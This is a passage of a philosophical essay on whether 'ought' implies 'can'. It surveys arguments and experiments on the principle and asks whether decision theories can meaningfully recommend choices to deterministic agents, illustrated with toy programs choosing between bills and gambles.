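*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) begins with a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9:00 and went to the movies instead. At 8:57, with nothing written, he asks his professor what he should do. The professor says he should hand in a paper by 9:00. The student asks how she can advise something she knows he can't do. She answers that she is not giving advice, only pointing out that he has an obligation.

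Someone who tells the professor that "ought" implies "can" might mean any of these claims:

- It is false that the student should hand in a paper by 9:00.
- It is pointless to tell him to.
- It is unfair to blame him for not doing so.

The professor can accept that telling the student is pointless and still deny that what she said is false. Blame is a separate matter, since the student is to blame for going to the movies but would not be if he had spent the month in a coma. Step 3 requires the recommendation to be false. If recommending the $10 is merely pointless, the theory is unhelpful to the program but not mistaken.

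Vranas defends the claim about falsity. In his version, the concept of obligation guarantees that anyone who has an obligation at a given time also has the ability and the opportunity, at that time, to fulfill it. The obligation can be moral or prudential, and it depends on the agent's actual situation, not on her beliefs. Ability consists of skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation that lets her use them, so a good chess player has no opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. A woman who can't bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet still counts as able to do it.

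### Reasons to do the impossible

Vranas's argument has three premises. If an agent has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it. If she has a reason to do it, it is one of her potential actions. If it is one of her potential actions, she can do it. The last premise is true by his definition of "potential action", so most of the dispute is about the middle one. He supports it by arguing that if people had a reason to do whatever would be good for them, a mother whose baby is in the path of a train would have a reason to run faster than light.

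Streumer's *I Ought to Reply, So I Can* (2018) gives three further arguments that reasons are limited by ability. One starts from claims that sound crazy, for example that Jane, an ordinary woman, has a reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery, or to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. Someone could reject these claims one at a time, with a rule against time travel and another against impossible deadlines, but Streumer thinks it is simpler to say that Jane has no reason to do what she can't do. Paul Henne and colleagues reply that Jane does have a reason to prevent slavery, because if she somehow went back and prevented it, she would be acting for a reason. Streumer answers that she would have a reason if she became able to do it, but that this doesn't show she has one now.

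Streumer next argues that tables have no reasons to act because they can't act, and that a person who can't perform an act likewise has no reason to perform it. Henne and colleagues object that tables lack reasons because they lack rationality and intentions. Streumer replies with the example of Kate, who is irreversibly paralyzed but fully rational. If rationality and intentions were enough for having reasons, she could have reasons to perform many acts that she can't perform.

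The third argument is about deliberation. If people could have reasons to do the impossible, they would have reasons to go back in time and prevent slavery and the world wars, and the suffering involved would make these reasons outweigh nearly all their others. Anyone who deliberated properly would then conclude that she should prevent these events, and would try to. This result could be avoided if people should try only what they can do. But then a reason to do the impossible would never affect anyone's deliberation, and Streumer doubts that it would be a reason at all.

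Ulrike Heuer takes the middle position that people can have a reason to do something they can't do, as long as they can take efficient steps toward it. On this view, a scientist might have a reason to cure a disease even if she can only bring a cure closer. Streumer (2010) disputes this view in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*.

Streumer's arguments are convincing about time travel, but they don't show which sense of "can" the principle needs. Jane would fail to prevent slavery and Kate would fail to move, however hard they tried. The conditional analysis of ability correctly implies that neither can do these things, and it also implies that the program can take the $10. It doesn't sound crazy to say that the program has a reason to take the $10, and trying to take it would not be pointless.

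### Broken promises and uncontrollable acts

The best-known objection to the principle that "should" implies "can" comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at 6:00, but at 5:00 he goes to a movie theater 65 minutes from the meeting place. He can then no longer keep his promise, so the principle implies that he no longer has to. Yet if Adams calls from the theater at 6:00, Brown can naturally say that Adams ought to be at the meeting place, even though Brown knows he can't be. The principle also seems to let people escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfill them.

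Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, much as "some of the students passed" suggests that not all of them did. On this view, if someone cannot do something, saying that they ought to do it is odd but not false. *‘Ought Implies Can’* objects that a speaker can cancel such a suggestion, for example by adding "in fact, they all passed", but often cannot cancel the link between "ought" and "can".

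Vranas replies to cases like Adams's with the example of a man who is due to marry a woman in Boston at 9:00 but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If he calls her at 8:57, she may well say that he ought to be there by 9:00. But if he then asks what he should do, she will tell him to come back as soon as he can, not by 9:00. She could also say "you ought to be here" at 9:01, when everyone agrees that the original obligation has ended. Vranas takes her to be blaming him or saying what would have been fitting. On his view, the obligation ended once the man could no longer fulfill it, and others replaced it, such as the obligation to apologize. The man is still to blame, because he boarded the plane while he could still have kept his promise.

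Vranas gives another example to show that an obligation can end before its deadline. You promised to return a friend's rare book by 9:00 today, but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please your friend just as much. You clearly should buy and deliver it. If the original obligation were still in force, you would have to deliver both copies by 9:00, and nobody thinks you do.

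The philosopher Peter Graham rejects the principle that "should" implies "can" because of what it implies about the use of force. Suppose a surgeon has an irresistible compulsion to kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. A bystander may use force to stop the surgeon, and a natural explanation is that the surgeon would be acting wrongly. If so, the surgeon should refrain even though he can't. But the patient's right not to be killed may justify the force by itself, just as people may restrain a dangerous sleepwalker who is doing nothing wrong. Vranas takes a similar view of an imaginary pyromaniac who starts fires uncontrollably whenever she smells a certain perfume. During these fits, he says, she is like a malfunctioning robot, and the concept of obligation doesn't apply to her. But he thinks people with ordinary compulsions, such as kleptomaniacs, can refrain, because kleptomaniacs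 generally don't steal in front of police officers.

Both sides may be right about some uses of the word. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, holds that "ought" picks out the best of the possibilities under consideration in a conversation, which depend on the conversation's purpose. When people are deliberating or giving guidance, they consider only acts that the agent can perform, so "ought" implies "can". When they are stating an ideal, it does not. Someone watching from the beach as a man drowns can truly say, "I ought to save him, but can't get past the sharks." When people are assigning blame, "ought" implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for being unable. The professor's remark is therefore true as a statement of an ideal but useless as guidance. If Bradley is right, step 3 may be correct about advice to the program but not about a verdict on what it did.

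### What people say in experiments

If the principle is part of what "ought" means, we would expect ordinary speakers to generally follow it. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) tested this in eight experiments with online participants in the United States. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who promises to pick up Brown at the airport but cannot because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. They chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". "Obligated but not able" was chosen by 80% in the accident version and 88% in the depression version.

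Only 13 people (32%) agreed that depression left Walter "literally unable", compared with 100% for the accident, but even among those 13, 92% said he was still obligated. In a second experiment, 160 people read about a playground worker who sees broken glass but can't pick it up because of paralysis in his legs or a panic attack. Between 88% and 98% of each group said that he "ought" or had a "duty" to pick it up despite being unable to. In the first experiment, however, participants' average agreement that Walter deserved blame, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.95 after the accident and 4.49 with depression. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

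A study by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues (2016), described in Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), varied whether the agent was to blame for his inability. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, he decides not to go and stays home until 11:45. In the other, his car breaks down. Streumer reports that 60% of participants said Adams ought to keep his promise when he had caused the inability himself, while 68% denied it when his car had broken down. The second result conflicts with what Buckwalter and Turri found in their car accident case, and it suggests that some people use "ought" to express blame.

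Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that the wording of the answers produced Buckwalter and Turri's result. Walter's story contains an obligation followed by an inability, so "obligated but not able" is a good summary of it even for someone who thinks the accident ended the obligation. They gave the accident story to 123 people, divided into three groups that saw differently worded answers:

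| Wording of the answers | People | Obligated though unable | Not obligated and unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "obligated, but not able" | 41 | 88% | 12% |
| "Obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 42 | 5% | 88% |
| Original wording with the inability first | 40 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The first row replicates Buckwalter and Turri's finding, and the second shows the opposite result. The word "because" may have pushed people toward one answer by supplying a reason for it. But reversing the order of the clauses, which adds no reason, still removed nearly half of the apparent support for an impossible obligation. In four later studies with a revised design, Kurthy and colleagues found that most participants' answers fit the principle. Streumer reports that Derek Leben got similar results with answers that specified when the obligation held.

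The original experiments therefore don't show that most people reject the principle. Even a clear majority against it might not persuade Vranas, who thinks a conceptual connection can be hard to notice. Henne and colleagues think that if competent speakers say that someone ought to do what they know he can't, then "ought" doesn't imply "can" by its meaning.

### From car accidents to fixed choices

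Findings about promises may not apply to decision theory. A promise gives another person a claim, so Walter still owes Brown at least an explanation when he can't keep his promise. If someone has glued the $10 bill to the table, nobody has a claim on the program, and the idea that it should still take the bill has little appeal. Buckwalter and Turri also found that people judged moral obligations differently from a non-moral one.

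The "should" of decision theory also depends on what the agent believes, whereas the obligations Vranas discusses depend on the facts. He describes someone who has every reason to think that pressing a button at midnight will prevent a train crash, but who inexcusably forgets to press it. Unknown to her, the button was broken. Vranas says she had no objective obligation to press it, but given her information, she should have. Arguments for his principle don't automatically apply to a "should" that depends on the agent's beliefs.

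Schwarz gives an example about rational choice that does support the principle. Jones is lost in the woods with a map on his phone, but the battery is dead. It would be absurd to insist that he should consult the map. Now suppose the phone works, but Jones refuses to look at the map out of pride, and the past and the laws of nature settle that he will refuse. It still seems right to say that he should look at it. His failure to look may be equally determined in both cases, but only the dead battery would stop him if he chose to look.

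Broken legs and car accidents, like the flat battery, would defeat the agent whatever he chose, so judgments about them don't show whether people would withdraw a "should" because of determinism alone. A better test would give people two stories about a healthy, unhindered agent who makes a bad choice, and add to one of them that the past and the laws of nature had settled the choice. If people who understood this stopped saying that the agent should have chosen differently, that would support step 3. If they still said it, that would count against applying the principle to determined choices.

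The usual defense of the principle in cases of broken promises also fails if "can" means "can, given the past and the laws". Vranas and Streumer explain why Adams is to blame by pointing to an earlier time when he could still have kept his promise. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws never allowed him to keep it, so on this reading he was never obligated to meet Brown, even when he promised to.

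Paul Saka uses this kind of result against the principle. If determinism is true and rules out free will, agents can do only what they actually do. The principle then implies that they are obligated to do only what they actually do, so nobody violates an obligation. But murderers violate an obligation to refrain from murder. Vranas replies that there is no contradiction in a world where nobody violates an obligation, since it might contain no murderers. This answers Saka's formal argument, but the actual world contains murderers. Anyone who thinks that these murderers should have refrained, and that "should" implies "can", has to accept that the murderers could have refrained in the relevant sense. If determinism is true, they couldn't have refrained given the past and the laws of nature, so the relevant sense must be a different one.

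*Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* points out that an argument from determinism must use the same sense of "can" throughout. On the conditional analysis, determinism doesn't clearly take away the ability to do otherwise. Ishtiyaque Haji replies that it still takes away the *opportunity* to do otherwise. But in the ordinary sense, a program with a $10 bill within reach of its arm has an opportunity to take it. Haji's reply helps step 3 only if there is some further reason to think that a determined choice removes the opportunity to do otherwise, as an opponent's refusal to play removes the opportunity for a game of chess.

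### Which views need the principle

Hedden's restriction of options to decisions depends on the principle that "should" implies "can". Pollock restricts options because the standard formula would misjudge acts that an agent may fail to perform, and it would do so even if the principle were false.

Compatibilists can reject the principle, or they can accept it and need only say that the program can take the $10 in the sense that matters for advice. The philosopher Spencer goes further and argues that someone can be able to do the impossible. Hausmann (2026), in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible*, objects that such a person would have inconsistent obligations. Compatibilists don't need Spencer's claim if they deny that determinism makes the act impossible in the relevant sense.

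Someone who uses decision theory as a criterion of rightness can do without the principle that "should" implies "can" by treating the theory's verdicts as ideals in Bradley's sense. The repairs to CDT by Sandgren and Williamson and by Kment don't need the principle either, since neither rejects a bet on the grounds that the agent cannot take it.

The problem is hardest for FDT, which recommends an output for a decision function. If the function outputs "take the $5", any other output for the same input is logically impossible. According to Vranas, even opponents of "ought implies can", including Sinnott-Armstrong, accept that nobody ought to do what is *logically* impossible. For example, nobody has an obligation to disprove the Pythagorean theorem, even if a god commands it. FDT's supporters must either reject this weaker principle or explain why it doesn't apply. They could point out that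 no search for a disproof would succeed, whereas the function's output depends on how it compares the two bills. That explains why the comparison matters, but it doesn't make the recommended output logically possible.

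## Is advice useless if the agent will follow it anyway?

Step 4 of the dilemma is about agents that do what a decision theory recommends. If the program is certain to take the $10, recommending the $10 seems to change nothing. Philosophers argued about a similar claim more than two thousand years ago.

### The lazy argument

Cicero, in *On Fate*, discusses an argument against calling a doctor, known as the lazy argument:

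1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate determines everything, but he rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated together. A wrestler can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case it is false that he would recover without calling one.

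Some invented numbers show why the argument is tempting. Let recovery be worth 100 and the doctor's fee cost 5.

| | Fated to recover | Fated not to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 95 | −5 |
| Don't call | 100 | 0 |

Not calling the doctor is better by 5 whether or not the patient recovers, much as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is better by 1,000 whatever the closed box contains. But the patient's recovery may depend causally on the call, whereas the contents of the box don't depend causally on the agent's choice. If the doctor raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 90%, calling has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 and not calling has an expected value of 30, so CDT and EDT both recommend calling.

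In an article on the lazy argument, Shanshashvili quotes the Stoicism scholar Keith Seddon, who objects that Chrysippus has not weakened the fatalist's position, because if the patient's recovery was fated, so was his call to the doctor. This is true, but it is a different complaint. It may show that the patient had no real say in whether he called, but it doesn't show that calling made no difference to his health.

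### Two meanings of "anyway"

Step 4 repeats the lazy argument's mistake if it assumes the program would take the $10 whether or not the theory favored it. Suppose the program calculates the expected utility of each bill and takes the one with the higher score. It takes the $10 because the $10 scores higher, and it would have taken the other bill if that had scored higher. The program would not have taken the $10 without making this comparison, so "it would take the $10 anyway" is true only in the sense that the program is certain to take it.

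For some agents, the second meaning is also true. A program whose entire code is "take the $10" would take it without comparing anything. A friend's advice can also be redundant if the agent would have reached the same conclusion alone. But this depends on how the agent works and doesn't follow from determinism.

*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) discusses the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, whose orders really are useless. The king wants everyone to obey him, so he commands only what he expects to happen. When the prince asks him to order a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises to give the order at about twenty to eight that evening. Hubin thinks the trouble with these orders is that the king fits them to what would have happened without them, not that everyone obeys them.

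Unlike the king, a decision theory that compares the values of both bills doesn't derive its recommendation from a forecast of what the program will do. A theory does resemble the king if its only option is the act the agent will perform.

### Ten choices

A decision theory also applies to more than one choice. Suppose two deterministic programs, Bold and Careful, each face ten choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Bold always picks the option with the largest possible prize, however unlikely. Careful maximizes expected utility, counting each dollar as one unit of utility.

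| Choice | Sure amount | Gamble | Bold's expected payoff | Careful's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 50% chance of $20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | $6 | 10% chance of $20 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | $4 | 80% chance of $10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | $7 | 20% chance of $15 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | $3 | 50% chance of $12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | $8 | 10% chance of $50 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | $5 | 90% chance of $10 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | $9 | 25% chance of $16 | 4 | 9 |
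| 9 | $2 | 70% chance of $10 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | $6 | 5% chance of $20 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | | 55 | 76 |

Careful always follows the theory's recommendation, so according to step 4 the theory is useless to it. Bold follows the recommendation only in the odd-numbered choices. Neither program could have chosen differently without running different code. But the theory still explains why Careful's expected earnings are $21 higher than Bold's, although Bold might win more by luck.

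The theory also helps an engineer repair Bold. Both programs take the gamble in every odd-numbered choice, so she would find nothing wrong if she saw only those. In choice 8, Bold gives up a sure $9 for a gamble worth $4 on average, which suggests that it ignores the 75% chance of winning nothing. If she makes it multiply each prize by its probability, it will choose as Careful does. Giving Bold a list of the ten correct answers would also raise its total to 76, but the list would not help with an eleventh choice, while the theory would apply to that choice and to the next program she builds.

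Chess programs are a more familiar example. When two deterministic programs play each other, someone with a faster computer could predict the whole game. Each program still examines many moves it never makes and uses its own criteria to choose the one it does make. A program with different criteria would have chosen different moves, and some programs win much more often than others. Knowing that the game is predetermined wouldn't make the search unnecessary, because that fact doesn't reveal which move is good.

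Unlike these programs, people can accept a decision theory without acting on it. A student who concludes that she should study may still watch television. So even if determinism is true, we cannot assume that a person will follow good advice just because she agrees with it.

### Principles that nobody can break

A more serious argument for step 4 is that a principle isn't a recommendation if the agent can't violate it. Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why people should take the means to their ends. She criticizes empiricists such as Hume for failing to explain how this principle can guide anyone. On her reading, Hume identifies people's ends with whatever they actually pursue, so they follow the principle whatever they do. But Korsgaard thinks imperatives are for "beings who may follow them or not".

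If she is right, expected utility theory may give Careful no recommendations. It would only describe how Careful works, as the law of gravity describes how fruit falls.

Jeremy Fix (2019), in *The Error Condition*, distinguishes norms from descriptions by whether a violation makes them false. A supposed law of gravity would be false if fruit fell faster than it allows, but driving on the left in America doesn't make American traffic law false. By this test, expected utility theory is a norm, since a program that took the $5 would be making a mistake, not refuting the theory.

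Fix pairs the requirement that error be possible with the more familiar principle that "should" implies "can". If "can" means "can, given the past and the laws", these two requirements produce both sides of the dilemma for a deterministic agent. An agent that will do A can't do anything else, so it is false that it should do something else. It also can't fail to do A, so it is false that it should do A. No norm, including the norm against murder, would then apply to any deterministic agent. On the conditional analysis of ability, however, both requirements allow a theory to recommend the $10 to a program that compares the bills.

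The requirement may also be weaker than Korsgaard suggests. Fix explains that Douglas Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, accepts that a norm requires the possibility of error but denies that every agent subject to the norm must be able to err. Lavin requires only that some kind of act would violate the norm if the agent did it. One of his reasons is that a perfectly rational agent, whose good reasoning always leads her to act correctly, seems possible. If norms applied only to agents who can go wrong, they would not apply to her. On Lavin's version, Careful is subject to the theory's norm because taking the gamble in choice 8 would violate it.

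Fix goes further and denies that agents have a separate ability to violate norms. A person who can walk may trip, but tripping is a failure of her ability to walk and not a separate ability. If people had separate abilities to comply and to deviate, they would need a rule about which one to use, and they could then ask whether to comply with that rule. Fix adds that outside forces can cause even a perfectly skilled agent to fail. A deterministic person is therefore subject to norms as long as things can go wrong when she acts. Fix attributes abilities of this kind only to organisms, so a program would need a similar account based on what its designer built it to do.

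This may also help with a difficulty in Korsgaard's position. Korsgaard (2024) argues in *How We Can Be Free* that conforming to certain principles of reason is part of what it is to act. This seems to imply that anyone who violates them isn't acting at all, so nobody could act badly. But if violations are failures in acting, as tripping is a failure in walking, a person can act badly.

In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay (2009) accepts that it must be possible to violate a norm, and he uses this requirement to argue that reason never commands people to take the means to their ends. He also requires a command of reason to be evidently reasonable. Suppose a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring but can get one only by stealing it. It would be unreasonable to insist that he steal it, so the norm has to let him give up his end instead. Finlay corrects the norm several times in this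 way and argues that no version meets both requirements.

Finlay requires only that it be *logically* possible to act otherwise. People whose actions are determined meet this condition, because acting differently would not be a contradiction, but a decision function does not, because its output for a given input is logically fixed. So FDT has trouble even when it recommends the function's actual output, since the function could not logically violate that recommendation.

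Hubin's examples suggest that even Finlay's weaker condition is too strong. In one, a man at a lecture wrongly thinks the speaker's proof contains a fallacy, but he keeps quiet because he thinks it rude to expose a guest's fallacies in public. The proof is valid, so he could not have exposed a fallacy in it, yet his norm of politeness still guided him. The example depends on his mistake about the proof, but it shows that a norm can affect what someone does even when violating it is logically impossible. A function that has not finished its calculation may likewise be guided by a principle it can't violate.

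Kant's view is a possible compromise. According to Tolley (2006), Kant held that moral laws become norms when they apply to beings whose inclinations can obstruct their reason. By analogy, one might say that expected utility theory describes how Careful chooses and is a norm for Bold. "Should" would then be the wrong word for Careful, but the theory would still explain why Careful does better.

### When choices define preferences

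The charge of uselessness is correct about one interpretation of decision theory. Some economists and philosophers say that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she would choose it, and they define utility as a number that represents these preferences. On this interpretation, a program that takes the $5 prefers the $5, so the $5 has more utility for it. Expected utility theory then endorses taking the $5, just as it would have endorsed taking the $10 if the program had done that.

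Hubin quotes Amartya Sen's observation that if preference is defined this way, people can hardly avoid maximizing their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin thinks even inconsistency is not an exception. The standard example is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay a dollar for each of three exchanges and end up with the item she started with, $3 poorer. Hubin compares her with Arnold, who visits a spa where entering each room costs a dollar. Arnold pays to go from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the Jacuzzi. He is not irrational, because he wanted some time in each room. If behavior is the only evidence, the woman may likewise have wanted to own each item for a while, so no pattern of behavior can prove that someone has violated the theory.

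José Luis Bermúdez thinks this problem is part of a larger one. According to Buchak's (2009) review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he considers whether a decision theory can guide agents, assess their choices, and also explain and predict what they do. If choices define preferences, the theory can give some guidance by requiring consistency. But it can't rule out any choice in a new situation, because whatever the agent chooses there will reveal a new preference. It also can't explain her choice by a preference that is just that choice.

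One repair is to count only "considered" preferences, which a person reveals when her choice agrees with what she says she prefers. If someone says she prefers the $10 but takes the $5, she has to decide which preference to endorse as her considered one. Bermúdez argues that she can't do this without already having a considered preference about which one to endorse, and so on without end.

A second repair defines utility by how good the outcomes really are, whatever the agent chooses. We can then use the theory to criticize a choice in a new situation. Bermúdez objects that this utility cannot guide the agent, because she can rely only on her own beliefs about what is good. He concludes that no version of decision theory can fill all three roles, and that none can fill any one of them without filling the others.

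Buchak agrees with much of the first conclusion but doubts the second. She thinks we may be able to use a theory to assess choices correctly even if agents can't use it to make them. For instance, an observer can criticize someone for overlooking an option, even though that person couldn't have considered the oversight while deliberating.

Hubin responds by not defining preferences in terms of choices. He describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by keeping the peace. Only standing up to her mother would work, so her ends give her a reason to do that even though she isn't trying to. The program choosing between the bills can make a similar mistake. If its designer built it to collect money and a scoring error leads it to take the $5, the error explains its choice better than a preference for $5 bills does.

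### Wanting not to maximize expected utility

Even if choices don't define preferences, someone could have a desire that makes the theory impossible to violate. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz imagines a person whose only desire is to avoid maximizing expected utility. He suggests that all her options will then have equal expected utility, though he says the argument for this isn't trivial.

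Suppose an agent wants only to fail to maximize expected utility, and she knows this. Roughly, if some option had less expected utility than the best one, choosing it would get her what she wants, so it would be the best option after all. This is a contradiction, so all her options must have the same expected utility. Whatever she chooses, she maximizes expected utility and fails to get what she wants. The theory permits every option, so it doesn't help her choose. Other people can still violate the theory, so by Lavin's standard her case doesn't show that it isn't a norm.

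The result is stranger if she also likes apples. Suppose she is choosing between an apple, which is worth 1 to her, and a banana, which is worth nothing in itself, and that not maximizing expected utility is worth 2 to her.

| Supposed to maximize expected utility | Value of the apple | Value of the banana | Option that is actually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 | 2 | Banana |
| Only the banana | 3 | 0 | Apple |
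| Both | 1 | 0 | Apple |

Every row is self-contradictory, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options can't have a well-defined expected utility. His argument doesn't require her choice to be predetermined.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose an engineer builds a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by reading a recommendation on a screen and taking the other bill. If the screen displays "take the $5", the program takes the $10, and vice versa. Let *f*(*r*) be the program's act after it reads recommendation *r*. The recommendation matches the act only if *f*(*r*) = *r*, which is true of neither recommendation. Ismael's device, which does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts to it, works the same way.

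Saint-Exupéry's king has a similar problem with the little prince, who yawns when he shouldn't and is too frightened to yawn when the king orders him to. The king then orders him sometimes to yawn and sometimes not to. The king can get the prince to obey only by giving an order that leaves open whether he should yawn now.

The contrary program shows that no theory can make announcements that every possible agent will obey. But a recommendation, unlike a prediction, may still be right when the program defies it, because the $10 bill is worth more than the $5 bill whatever the screen displays.

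An adviser who wants the program to earn money should therefore display "take the $5". She can use decision theory to choose this message, since her own options are the two messages, which are worth $10 and $5. If the program faced the ten choices between sure amounts and gambles, announcing the better option each time would give it an expected total of only $34, while announcing the worse option each time would give it $76. But she has to work out which option is better before she can choose the announcement. She is like someone who accepts a self-effacing theory, because she uses the theory to find the best result and then gives different instructions.

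The engineer could also remove the screen and have the program calculate the theory's recommendation itself, then do the opposite. If the theory recommends the $10, the program takes the $5. An adviser could no longer get it to take the $10 by recommending the $5. The program would disobey any theory it could run, so no theory can successfully guide every agent that can calculate its recommendations. The engineer can still use the theory to see that she should rewrite the code.

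A more serious problem arises if the program *wants* to defy the theory. Suppose it values defiance at 20 and each dollar at 1. If the theory recommends only the $10, taking the $5 is worth 5 + 20 = 25, while taking the $10 is worth 10. If the theory recommends only the $5, taking the $10 is worth 30 and taking the $5 is worth 5. If the theory permits either bill, the program can't defy it, and the $10 is better by 10 to 5, so the theory should have recommended only the $10. So no recommendation is correct, whether or not anyone announces it. The same problem would arise for an agent whose choice was not fixed in advance, so determinism is not the cause.
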